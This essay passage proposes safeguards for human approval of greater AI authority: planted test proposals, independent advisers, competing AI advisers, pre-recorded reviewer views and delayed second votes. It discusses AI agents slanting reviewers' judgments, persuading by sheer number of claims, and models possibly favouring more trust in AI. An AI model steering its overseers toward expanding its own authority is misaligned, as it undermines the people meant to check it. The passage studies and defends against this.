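The supplier also has an interest in the outcome, which may be less obvious to officials than a lobbyist's because they know who pays the lobbyist. English law has a rule that could help. If one person relies on another's advice and then gives the adviser a gift that ordinary motives do not explain, the courts presume undue influence, and the adviser has to show that the giver decided freely. An approval that expands the authority of the system that advised the approver resembles such a gift. Under a similar rule, the supplier would have to show that the approver had other advice, instead of critics having to prove that she did not.

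### Testing the reviewers

The most direct safeguard is to plant flawed proposals as a test, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest for AI companies. They point to precedents in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know alongside real patients' samples.

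Such a test would expose a reviewer who approves everything. It probably overstates how well reviewers do in normal work, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test. It also measures only whether reviewers catch flaws. In the trial of 50 analysts, every option was defensible, so a reviewer could pass every such test and still adopt the agent's preferences each time. The company shouldn't write the flawed proposals itself or let its AI write them, because reviewers would then practise only on the kinds of mistake the company already knows about.

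The trial suggests a way to test reviewers on matters of judgment. An organisation could give two groups the same proposal and evidence but opposite AI recommendations. If each group follows its recommendation, the reviewers are adding very little. The test is suitable only for practice cases or past decisions, since nobody should settle a real approval by chance. Reviewers would also have to know in general terms that such tests happen.

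### Advice from elsewhere

Evidence from people with nothing to gain would expose slanted tests and missing results. Under English law, as set out by the House of Lords in 2001, a bank that accepts a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts must take reasonable steps to make sure that a solicitor has explained the risks to her without her husband present. Otherwise, the bank may be unable to enforce the guarantee, even if it did nothing wrong itself. A company seeking more authority for its AI could similarly have to fund an adviser for the approver without choosing who it is.

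An independent adviser may still use the same AI as everyone else, and METR's team had access to Anthropic's models. An outside report should therefore state which AI systems its authors used and for which judgments. Financial independence would not have protected the 50 analysts, who had no stake in the fictional farms.

Using several competing AI advisers would help to reveal choices that a single agent had made without pointing them out. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports an experiment that gave two coding agents a slanted starting view and compared how their choices changed across 193 modelling decisions. One agent's changes were essentially unrelated to the other's, so a second agent would often have differed from the first. The organisers could also assign one adviser to argue for each option, which would make the advocacy open.

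This would not catch a preference that all the advisers share. Competing companies would all gain if the public trusted AI with more decisions, and their models could favor that outcome without any agreement between them. Competing advisers might also overwhelm the approver with claims. Since persuasion depends more on the number of claims than on their accuracy, the adviser who makes more claims has an advantage, whether or not it is right. A limit on length would be a simple remedy, because holding the AI to human speed and length removed its lead over the coached debaters.

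### Time away from the machine

Deliberating without AI removes its influence during the discussion but not what people absorbed from it beforehand, and it also means giving up AI's help. A citizens' assembly can do without that help fairly easily, since human experts can answer its questions over several weekends. A team checking the code of a frontier model probably can't, given how many flaws the unassisted analysts left in their work.

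An easier compromise is for reviewers to write down their own view before they consult an AI. Many of the 50 analysts would still have switched, but the organisation would have a record of who switched and could ask why. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. A dated note of the expert's first opinion would let others check that assumption in a particular case. Some reviewers would write whatever they expected the AI to recommend, so the note should include reasons.

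A second vote after a delay is the best protection against a burst of persuasion just before the first. If the effect of a conversation falls from about 13 points to 2 within a year, a majority that depended on it will probably be gone by then. The delay would not protect against influence that continues between the votes, as it would with daily use of an assistant, and the companies could campaign again before the second.

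A different result in a second vote would not prove that the first was manipulated, because people's standards change for many reasons. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 researchers rated the same research idea more than once, and the ratings rose over time. Holding two votes therefore shows whether support lasts, but organisers would still need to ask voters each time what they had read and which assistants they had used. The answers would be incomplete, judging by the 15% of analysts who mentioned their agent, so a regulator might learn more by asking the AI companies how their models had answered questions about the vote during the campaign.
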